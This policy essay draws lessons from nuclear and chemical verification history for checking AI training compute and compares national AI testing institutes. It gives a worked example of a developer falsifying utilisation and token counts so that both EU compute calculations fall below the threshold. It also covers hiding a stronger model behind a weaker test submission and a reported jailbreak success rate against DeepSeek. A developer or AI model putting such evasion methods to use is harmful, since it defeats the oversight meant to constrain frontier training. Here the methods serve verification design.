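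An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave, and the fastest travels through rock about 1.7 times as fast as the next. For a fairly close event, each second between the two arrivals corresponds to roughly 8 kilometres, so a gap of 50 seconds puts the source about 400 kilometres away. Seismologists can draw a circle around each of three stations, using its distance from the source as the radius, and the explosion took place where the circles meet. They can also distinguish explosions from most earthquakes in the recordings, because an explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, whereas most earthquakes are slips along a fault. Seismologists can learn nearly all of this from earthquakes and quarry blasts.

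Estimating the size of a bomb is harder, because the same explosion shakes hard rock more than soft rock. Seismologists need recordings of explosions whose size and surroundings they know, and only states that test nuclear weapons can provide these recordings. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's test sites for this purpose in the Joint Verification Experiment.

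Sweden, which has no nuclear weapons, was a leader in seismic verification. But it had earlier run a nuclear weapons programme, so its success doesn't show how well a country without such experience would have done. Some of its knowledge of explosions may have come from that programme, or its seismologists' skill in seismology may have been enough.

### Checking a warhead without looking inside

Norway is a better test. In 2007 four Norwegian research institutes and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, began studying how outsiders could check that a state had dismantled a warhead. In a joint paper, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the project as the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had attempted such research together.

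The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what Britain and Norway could discuss. Article I bars Britain from helping a state without nuclear weapons to get them, and Article II bars Norway from accepting such help. The British therefore could not explain how a warhead is built to the Norwegians, who were themselves obliged not to find out. Even explaining why a certain measurement would work might have revealed too much.

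Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reveals only whether it passed an agreed test. A detector picks up gamma rays from a closed container. Plutonium gives off gamma rays of characteristic energies, so the full reading would reveal what kind of material was inside. The detector passes the reading to an electronic unit, which compares it with the agreed criteria, lights a green or red lamp, and deletes the data.

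The later version of the device checks the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, because material for weapons contains relatively little plutonium-240. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both sides agree on a minimum ratio of 10 to 1. A sample at 15 to 1 gives a green light and a sample at 3 to 1 gives a red one, but inspectors who see green can't tell whether the ratio is 15 to 1 or 11 to 1. The minimum has to stay fixed, because if inspectors could change it between measurements, they could halve the range of possible ratios each time, and ten measurements would narrow it about a thousandfold.

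Both sides also have to trust what the unit's lamp shows. The Norwegians and the British designed the unit together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and can then take the old one apart to look for tampering. After the measurement, the inspectors can examine everything except the module that processed the data.

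In June 2009 the partners rehearsed an inspection in Norway with the roles reversed, so the exercise involved no British secrets. Norwegians played the hosts from "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling one of its last ten bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and it worked each time.

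Most of the problems they met had little to do with bomb design. They marked their seals with glitter, which falls in a pattern nobody can copy, and compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. This worked, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The British reported that the Norwegians brought a fresh view that challenged long-standing opinions. People who have guarded warheads all their lives may have stopped asking why they do it a certain way.

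In the rehearsal, the inspectors could follow a container from start to finish, but neither side could find a way to prove that it had held a real warhead at the start. A host could put suitable plutonium in a dummy, get the green light, and keep the real warhead elsewhere. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a declared item through dismantlement, but that its role in confirming the item as a warhead was unclear.

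### What the Norwegians could not find out

In December 2010 the partners held another exercise at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information. They gave out no building plans and described the facility in ambiguous language, so the inspectors misunderstood what it was for. Even after a tour, the inspectors could not identify the routes by which someone might smuggle material out.

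The hosts also would not discuss how their container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal on it would hold or whether a radiation detector would work through its walls. They worried that the hosts might fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules restricted the inspectors' time in the building and how they could communicate with each other. They left without a suitable inspection plan.

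The Norwegians failed at least partly because of secrecy, and the host would have refused the same drawings to an American weapons designer. But an experienced designer would probably have guessed more about the container and known which missing details mattered most. Experience of building something seems most useful when the host explains little, because the inspector has to work out the rest.

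Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that some information is classified only because it describes a site's guards and fences, and that a host could share it with inspectors and then change those arrangements, while keeping warhead designs secret. Carlson (2019) likewise argues that some steps in checking disarmament involve no sensitive information, so states without nuclear weapons can take part in them. IPNDV is a later group of states with and without nuclear weapons. According to its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants thought inspectors from many countries should be able to monitor dismantlement without learning dangerous secrets, though hard problems remained.

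By then the partners had moved on from testing the information barrier with cobalt. In 2012 they tried it on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed it to make the results more accurate. As of 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how to interpret its results on an unknown object in the field. They had avoided any information that could help Norway build a bomb, so a state that doesn't make warheads can evidently help design a good instrument for checking them.

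### Getting inspectors into the centrifuge halls

Rules about where inspectors may go raise different problems, and the best precedent comes from uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to a few per cent, and bombs need about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Enrichment plants connect many centrifuges into cascades, in which each stage enriches the gas slightly further. An operator could use a civilian plant to make material for a bomb by changing the piping or bringing in undeclared uranium.

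Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear plants, ran into this problem at Almelo in the Netherlands. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, one of the agency's negotiators recalls that the inspectors asked to enter the plant and the operator refused, because it didn't want visitors to learn how its centrifuges worked. The inspectors could work outside, but from there they couldn't rule out that someone was diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

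In November 1980 Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel (1984) points out in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that all six states had centrifuge technology. Only Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons, so the relevant experience was with centrifuges.

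In one of the American contributions, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), Gordon, Stewart and colleagues from the enrichment business studied how inspectors might check a centrifuge plant then planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They listed what inspectors might measure or look at, where they might stand, who might hold the instruments and what each check was for, which gave 290 combinations. They judged 84 of these feasible and grouped them into 14 preliminary strategies, then into 10 examples worth detailed study.

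Staff of the company that ran the Oak Ridge enrichment plant made many of these judgements after talking to specialists at three national laboratories. They considered having plant workers carry sealed radiation detectors through the hall while the inspectors waited outside. The inspectors would see no secrets, but would need a way to prove where each detector had been and whether the workers had used it properly. The team thought this might not be feasible. They also knew that the floor would be so crowded with centrifuges and pipes that a crane would have to lift replacement machines over them to an open central aisle. An inspector who knew this could work out where to watch for machines entering and leaving.

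For its 1987 study of a future chemical inspectorate, the Canadian Government had the University of Saskatchewan apply a similar method. The university team listed every way of checking a weapons store or a factory, ruled out those with physical or political obstacles, and matched the rest to the skills needed. Outsiders can clearly do this kind of work on paper, but the Canadians still needed trial inspections to estimate the resources required, whereas the Oak Ridge staff could start from a floor plan. Even so, the Oak Ridge staff warned that some of their choices rested on very preliminary calculations and that nobody had yet shown the strategies to be effective.

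The six governments reached agreement on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls unannounced, but only a limited number of times, and do the rest of their work outside. Operators therefore can't prepare for a visit, and inspectors have little time to study the machines. The same approach was to apply to every state with the technology.

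The builders' expertise was not enough on its own to produce an agreement on inspections. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found that disagreements, above all about access, had delayed a common approach for over a decade. The British, Germans and Dutch, who shared their enrichment technology and had understood centrifuges for years, also quarrelled during the project. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle the rules for Almelo without them. All three took part because they owned the secrets, and states without centrifuges had no chance to show whether they could have written equally good rules.

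### An old method in Iraq

Iraq is the most striking case of people recognising a process because they had once run it. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons materials and sent the IAEA to look for them. In May the first team visited Tarmiya, a large site north of Baghdad where Iraq claimed to make electrical transformers. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit Iraq's claim.

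The biggest building at Tarmiya measured about 80 by 120 metres and stood between two others full of one-megawatt transformers. According to Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, the team ruled out a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, which the site's attackers had considered likely during the war. Both men had served on inspection teams in Iraq, and Kay had led some.

Tarmiya was in fact a plant for electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first atomic bombs and later abandoned. A calutron shoots charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. Uranium-235 atoms are about 1.3% lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so their curve has a radius about 0.6% smaller. In Iraq's larger machines, where the curve had a radius of one metre, the two beams were only about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle. The method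 therefore needs enormous magnets, steady beams and a great deal of electricity to collect even a little uranium.

Between the first and second inspections, veterans of the wartime calutron programme examined photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya. Thorne lists their assessment among the things that made the situation far clearer. According to a history of Y-12, the American plant that had run the calutrons, one of these veterans was John Googin, a chemist who had worked there since 1944. The history credits him with quickly identifying the Iraqi sites from photographs and inspection data. The account is a tribute to a respected colleague and is not reliable on every detail. It says that missiles destroyed all the sites after he identified them, but Davis and Kay report that air raids had destroyed Tarmiya and its twin site during the war, before the inspections began.

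The veterans also had help. During the first inspection, an engineer fled Iraq and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs also showed the Iraqis digging up and moving large discs, which turned out to be magnets. Somebody had probably told the veterans what to look for before they saw the photographs. Their judgement may have been useful confirmation, but nobody can say whether they would have recognised Tarmiya without the defector, or whether the inspectors needed them to work it out.

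America's experience with calutrons also misled its intelligence analysts. According to Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, the Americans had discounted the machines because they had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s. The method was public. A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1991) had a 1958 book that described the machines, the problems they had caused in America and how to solve them. Davis and Kay add that the IAEA and independent experts made the same mistake, and that none of them considered how modern computer controls could improve an old machine. Iraq designed the machines to run 55% of the time, and 70 of them at Tarmiya would have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. When the war began, only eight were operating, and one of these was running 15–25% of the time.

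### Measuring a signal and recognising a process

Countries did best at inspecting what they had not built when inspectors had to measure a physical signal. Finnish chemists could identify a nerve agent, seismologists could locate an explosion, and Norwegians could help build a plutonium detector, because physics or chemistry determines the signal, whoever causes it. Countries relied on people who had run a process to recognise it in disguise or to decide what a visitor could safely see inside a plant.

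Inspectors can sometimes find an anomaly without having the expertise to explain it. At Tarmiya, they needed no experience of calutrons to notice that the building used too much electricity for a transformer factory, but they needed help to work out what else it could be. A good electrical engineer can find an anomaly like this, so an agency can call in the rare specialist to explain it rather than send one on every inspection.

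Measurement, in turn, often depends on something only a builder can provide. Seismologists need test explosions of known size, and the partners at Dounreay needed real plutonium. Even the Finns had to make the nerve agents they wanted to detect, although they learned enough by making very small amounts, which is far from running a weapons programme.

These are a few well-known cases, and several have another explanation. Secrecy as well as inexperience held the Norwegians back, and the Hexapartite states had property to protect. The evidence that non-builders can design good measurements is fairly strong, since it comes from three unrelated fields and includes tests with known answers. The evidence that inspectors need builders to recognize what they find is weaker because it rests mainly on Iraq, where the specialists also had a defector's story to guide them. That evidence supports having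 builders available but doesn't prove that inspectors without them would fail.

### Where the line falls in AI verification

Much of the proposed inspection of a data centre is measurement, such as counting chips and reading power meters, and requires little or no experience of training models. The sealed room that rechecks a company's answers is effectively an information barrier, since both sides help to set it up and it reveals little more than a pass or a fail. A country with good engineers but no large model of its own could work on any of these.

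Such a country could also copy Finland's tests. It could give several teams thousands of recorded answers labelled as coming from a known model, secretly include some from a different model, and ask the teams to find the substitutes. It could then publish how many substitutes each team missed and how many genuine answers it wrongly flagged. The organisers would have to run models to prepare the samples, but small public models would be enough, just as small quantities of nerve agent were enough for the Finns.

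Inspectors who have to judge what a month of computing was for face a problem closer to the one at Tarmiya. A power meter can show that a cluster did more computing than the declared job required, much as the cabinets showed that the transformer factory used too much electricity. Experience training large models should help inspectors explain the extra computing, although nobody has yet tested whether engineers with that experience do this better than other engineers.

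Access rules also require builders' expertise. Data-centre staff know which logs an inspector needs and which would reveal how a competitor trains its models. The staff of the Swiss supercomputing centre could probably help write such rules for a site like theirs. As with the centrifuges, though, the people who know most about this would also have the most to hide.

AI inspectors would have one large advantage over the Norwegians. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stops weapon states from teaching others how warheads work, but no comparable treaty stops a country from teaching foreign inspectors how to train a model. Governments and companies might still refuse for commercial or security reasons, but they could reconsider as part of an agreement. A state without its own programme could therefore learn far more than Norway was allowed to.

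The initialisation problem, however, would recur almost unchanged. A hash can show that the model running on a company's chips is the same file that passed an agreed test, but not that the company submitted its most capable model for the test. An experienced engineer might notice that the submitted model was suspiciously weak for the company's computing power, but would be making an educated guess that a better one existed.

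The calutrons also show that states that do build models can misjudge how others might cheat. Scher and Thiergart worry that cheats would spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. An engineer used to a fast, well-connected cluster might dismiss this as too slow and wasteful, as the Americans dismissed calutrons. But a government that wants to hide a programme may accept the waste. Inspectors should therefore calculate what a cheat could achieve with an inefficient method, even if no sensible company would use it.

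## What do state-run AI testing institutes show?

Britain has spent three years examining AI models trained by foreign companies. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, is the world's best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard. Yet The Indian Express reports that Britain has no major AI developer. If a state needed a national model programme to understand AI systems, the institute should have difficulty evaluating these models.

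Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and counts as foreign only because Google owns it. So although the British state has no large model of its own, some of the world's most experienced model builders work near the institute's offices. Britain is therefore a good test of whether a state needs its own programme, but it offers little evidence on whether a state can manage without any builders nearby.

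### What testers can learn from a finished model

An evaluation usually starts when a developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Testers set the model tasks they can score, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and repeat each task because the model's responses can vary. They also try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests. Then they tell the developer what they found. The British institute has done this since November 2023 and evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

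Tests like these show what a model can do, but very little about how the company trained it. Anyone with the model's file can count its parameters, which gives N in the rule of thumb for training compute. But the file is the same size whether the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens or 20 trillion, so D, the number of training tokens, remains unknown, and the run could have used twice the declared number of operations. Test scores offer a clue, because more training usually makes a model better, but better data and better methods do too. The file also doesn't show what the rest of the data centre was used for during the training run.

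Testers could still help inspectors with the initialisation problem, in which a company submits a weak model for an agreed test and withholds a stronger one. An institute that has tested dozens of models knows roughly how capable a model to expect from a company with a given number of chips. Testers can also compare the submitted model with published ones, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese published models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a leading company's declared best model were no better than a published one, testers would have good reason to ask whether the company had a stronger one.

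### How Britain built its institute

The institute gets about $80 million a year, judging by an AP comparison with its American counterpart. In October, the British finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Much of the AI Security Institute's expertise came with the people it hired. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, describes a team with direct experience of the frontiers of AI, drawn from around the world. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist and one of the people credited in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute attracted such people even though, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it pays less than private companies. Although it is the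 best-funded institute of its kind, it also buys in help. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on Find Tender, the government sought an outside partner for research and evaluations.

Some of the institute's published research involved training models as well as testing them. For a study in the journal *Science* of how AI persuades people, researchers gave some of the models extra training to make them more persuasive. Institute staff also worked on an experiment with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to find out whether leaving texts about biological threats out of the training data would make a model harder to misuse.

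Each of those models learned from about 550 billion tokens, so training one took

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations,

or about 300 times fewer than Apertus. A job of that size teaches people how to prepare data, choose settings and recognise a run that is going wrong. It would hardly teach them why 4,096 chips lose a third of the month, since the Swiss met many of their worst faults only when they used thousands of chips for weeks.

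People in Britain could learn this on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips of the type the Swiss used. When the government founded the institute, it promised the institute priority access to the machine. At the speed the Swiss reached, Isambard-AI could train a model like Apertus in about six weeks, if nothing went wrong and nobody else needed the machine. The engineers in Bristol who operate it would learn the most from such a run, but they don't work for the institute.

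Apart from the institute, much of the government's money for home-grown AI goes to chips and start-ups. The state has invested in Fractile, a chip designer whose latest funding round raised more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. A £180 million procurement programme has awarded one of its first two contracts to Doubleword, which wants to make the government's AI computing cheaper and more efficient. Inspectors need to know about chips and efficient computing, so these projects could help verification as much as a national model would. But firms in the programme keep the intellectual property they create, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, and officials won't acquire the know-how unless someone arranges for them to.

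The institute is known for testing and has yet to build a comparable reputation in verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise its record, which includes finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They suggest verification as one of several areas into which it could expand, together with ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. Since they present it as a new direction, verification is probably not yet a large part of the institute's work, though the institute has some of the necessary skills.

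### The access dispute of 2026

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, which stopped working for a while in September 2026.

The trouble began with Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.1. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA's account of the report, the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,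 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and both companies had launched new models two days before the news broke.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request also explains the refusal over Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic withheld the model without giving a reason, so the connection is unclear. Earlier in the year, Washington had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's long record of testing models before release, unless earlier reviews finished soon enough not to noticeably delay its tests.

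On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks between ministers and technology executives, including a gathering hosted by the King, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan didn't list the other models, so it was unclear from his announcement which OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute had received.

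Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. During that time the institute kept its staff, its tools and its ability to test models that anyone can download, but it could not count on access to the newest American models, which it exists to examine. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

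The British government has concluded that the country should build more of its own technology. That may be sensible for other reasons, but a British model would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. It might have given Britain something to bargain with. Testers could also have practised on it, though they can already use the published Chinese models for that. The institute had no right to see Mythos 5.1, so access was a favour that could be withdrawn. A treaty would give inspectors a right of access, as chemical weapons inspectors have. A state could still refuse them, but it would then be breaking an agreement.

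The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt the institute's standing at home. On 29 November, its directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter the next day when he called for an international agreement. A government can evidently take technical advice on AI seriously from people who have not built a national model, at least when it employs them.

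### America's small institute

The United States has more experienced model builders than any other country, but its testing body is small and unsettled. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

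According to former officials who spoke to AP, the government also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. By then, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems behave, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre still releases some work. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft testing guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without one. Such a guide is useful to other testers, but it doesn't include the results of the centre's own tests.

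So a large AI industry does not automatically give a government a strong testing body. It may even draw away the people such a body needs by paying them more. But the American government also has technical expertise outside the centre. The centre is supposed to work with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Much of what these departments and agencies know about AI is presumably secret.

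The 2025 reorganisation also gave the centre the job of assessing foreign AI systems, including checking them for backdoors. That autumn it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

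An American agency's tests of DeepSeek's models are about as close as anyone has come to one state's officials examining a rival's AI and publishing the result. The agency didn't need China's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. It has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone who doubts it can download the same models and repeat the tests. Doubters couldn't check the findings of a data centre inspection this way, because only the inspectors would have been inside.

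The tests also did not cover DeepSeek's training. Testers can at least search a finished model for a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a certain trigger sets off. But to find out how many chips DeepSeek used, and for how long, they would have had to rely on the company's account or on intelligence gathering.

### Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The European Union is the exception among these bodies because its law ties obligations to training compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and has had its full powers, including fines, since August 2026. Haggard and McKinney note that the EU left the rules for general-purpose models intact when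 it postponed other parts of the Act in July.

Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third below the threshold. When a model is just under the threshold, the office has to decide whether to believe the developer's figure.

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to calculate it. The developer can start from the model, multiplying parameters by tokens and by six, or from the hardware, using

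operations = number of chips × running time × peak rate per chip × utilisation.

An honest developer should get roughly the same answer both ways, so the office might use one figure to check the other, although the developer supplies the numbers for both.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The company uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and finishes in about 35 days at 40% utilisation. It then declares only 15 trillion tokens, which lowers the result of the first calculation to 9 × 10²⁴. It reports the chips and the 35 days truthfully but gives its utilisation as 30%. The second calculation also comes to 9 × 10²⁴, so both methods give the same false total, which is below the threshold.

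The low utilisation is the only clue that might expose the company, and it isn't proof, because the Swiss really did run at about 32%. The office would need somebody who could ask why a company with ordinary equipment and a commercial deadline had done no better than a university team on a shared supercomputer. Training experience helps most with this skill, and EU law has already created a need for it without a treaty.

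The AI Office can get people with model-building experience without training a model itself. The Act lets it demand documents, seek access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It could find these experts in European universities and supercomputing centres, including those that have trained public models. However, these powers mainly cover documents and models. The office has no sealed room in which to repeat part of a training run and no taps on the network cables, so a company could escape detection by keeping two sets of false records that agree with each other.

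European companies and American ones that sell in Europe also have more to lose than most states would under a treaty, because they face fines and their employees could report them. The AI Office can therefore get useful information with weaker checks than Cankaya's design assumes, since it doesn't have to suppose that a government is helping the company cheat. If the office publishes how it resolves doubtful compute figures, inspectors under a later agreement could start from the first official account of handling that problem.

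### Tests that several institutes run together

Nine national governments and the EU could in principle pool what they learn through an international network of testing institutes, which has existed since November 2024. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by Britain's science ministry (DSIT), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator.

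The members have published three joint exercises. In a 2024 pilot, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In the second exercise, led by Singapore, they gave two published models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. Both people and another AI model judged the answers, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others.

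The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants focused more on problems with the testing methods than on the models' scores.

These exercises resemble the Finnish tests of chemical laboratories, except that the Finnish organisers knew which samples contained a nerve agent and could count every laboratory's mistakes. Nobody knows the correct safety score for Llama, so two institutes that agree may be making the same mistake.

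A joint exercise on estimating training compute could be scored against a known answer. One institute could train a small model, record how many operations it took, and give the others the logs and power readings with the total removed. The others would estimate the total, and the first institute would publish how far off each estimate was. If the institutes with model builders on staff did clearly better, this would be direct evidence that training experience matters. The network's members already work together, but their joint exercises so far have all dealt with finished models.

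Leadership of the network has not depended on building models. Britain coordinates it without a national model, and Kenya could contribute tests in Kiswahili that the countries with the biggest data centres could not easily have matched. Part of Britain's influence comes from giving away Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators in the United States and several other national institutes use it. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office has promised details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). One of his aims is for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but the announcement does not mention checking how much compute developers use.

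### Do model building, testing and verification go together?

If building models led states to work on verification, states with national programmes should have produced more of that work than states without them. The table compares ten states. The last column includes work by universities and companies because governments have published so little.

| State | National model programme | Testing institute | Work on verifying compute or training |
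|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None for a large model; state money for chips and start-ups | AI Security Institute | A study of methods by Harack and colleagues at Oxford; Birmingham researchers exploring proofs of training compute |
| France | None run by the state; Mistral, a private firm, trains large models | INESIA, a national evaluation institute | The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab is exploring the same proofs |
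| Switzerland | Apertus | None known | Detailed records of a training run, written for other engineers |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Korea AI Safety Institute | None known |
| Japan | Noetra | AI Safety Institute Japan | None known |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, for South-East Asian languages | Institute based at a university | None known |
| India | Public computing and money for several firms | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None known |
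| Canada | None run by the state; Cohere, a private firm, trains large models | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon, from a state-funded research institute | None known | None known |
| China | State support for many developers | An association of several research bodies | DeepSeek's software for repeatable calculations, written for other purposes |

"None known" means that nothing prominent exists, and there may well be less visible work, especially in Chinese, Korean or Japanese.

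The table's columns don't show the pattern the claim suggests. Seven of the ten states have a national programme, and five of those also have a testing institute. All three states without a programme have an institute. Britain and France, the only two states with work aimed directly at verifying training, are both among those three. The Swiss and Chinese entries are by-products of model building, which inspectors might find useful.

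But ten states are far too few to show that a national programme makes no difference. Suppose somebody handed out the eight institutes among the ten states at random. The chance that all three states without a programme would get one is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 47%,

so the pattern would appear by luck almost half the time. It also depends on doubtful classifications. France and Canada both help private firms that train large models, and if that counts as a national programme, Britain is the only state left without one. China's association is a looser body than Britain's institute, and an Indian programme that funds several firms has little in common with a Swiss one in which public engineers did the work themselves.

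Another difficulty is that the model-building projects are recent. Apertus came out in September 2025, and Noetra and the Korean consortia are still at work, so their engineers have had little time to turn to verification. The British institute was founded at a summit on AI safety and began with people who already cared about AI safety. Britain's lead in the last column may reflect that interest, or the number of British universities and research groups working on AI policy.

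The table omits the United States because its companies would dominate any comparison, but much of the most detailed work on verification comes from there. Although the organisations behind the studies by Cankaya and by Baker and colleagues don't train large models as their main work, they can talk to the many people in the country who do, much as the British institute can hire from Google DeepMind. South Korea and Japan also have model builders, and their institutes could ask them to help with a first study of how to check a training run.

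## Does having its own models make a state a more credible inspector?

Knowing how to train a model would help a state's inspectors reach the right answer, but it wouldn't show anyone that they had reported it honestly. If South Korean engineers examined a Chinese data centre and reported a hidden training run, for example, China might say that South Korea was doing the United States a favour, and every other government would then have to decide whom to trust.

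Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating. An impartial inspector would catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest operators. If this inspector reports a violation, the chance that it is real rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector would have made the accusation regardless of the evidence. The same report then raises the chance of a real violation to only about 30%. If the inspector had perfect technical skill, the report would raise it to 36%, because the inspector could still be lying. A report from a less skilled inspector, who catches 70% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest operators but whom nobody suspects of bias, would raise it to 44%.

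Experience building models can therefore add little to an inspector's credibility while others doubt the inspector's motives. It is more useful to the government that has to read the inspector's report.

### Judging somebody else's evidence

A government without its own experts can accept or reject another state's report, but can't tell how strong it is. Reports based on spying are the hardest to judge. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which a state that learns of a violation from its intelligence agencies may not want to show the evidence, because it could reveal how the agencies got it. Its allies may hear only the conclusion and then have to decide on trust whether to act.

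A government with its own engineers could at least ask the inspectors good questions, such as what utilisation they assumed and how much time they allowed for crashes. The engineers behind Apertus could spot an unrealistic assumption without visiting the site.

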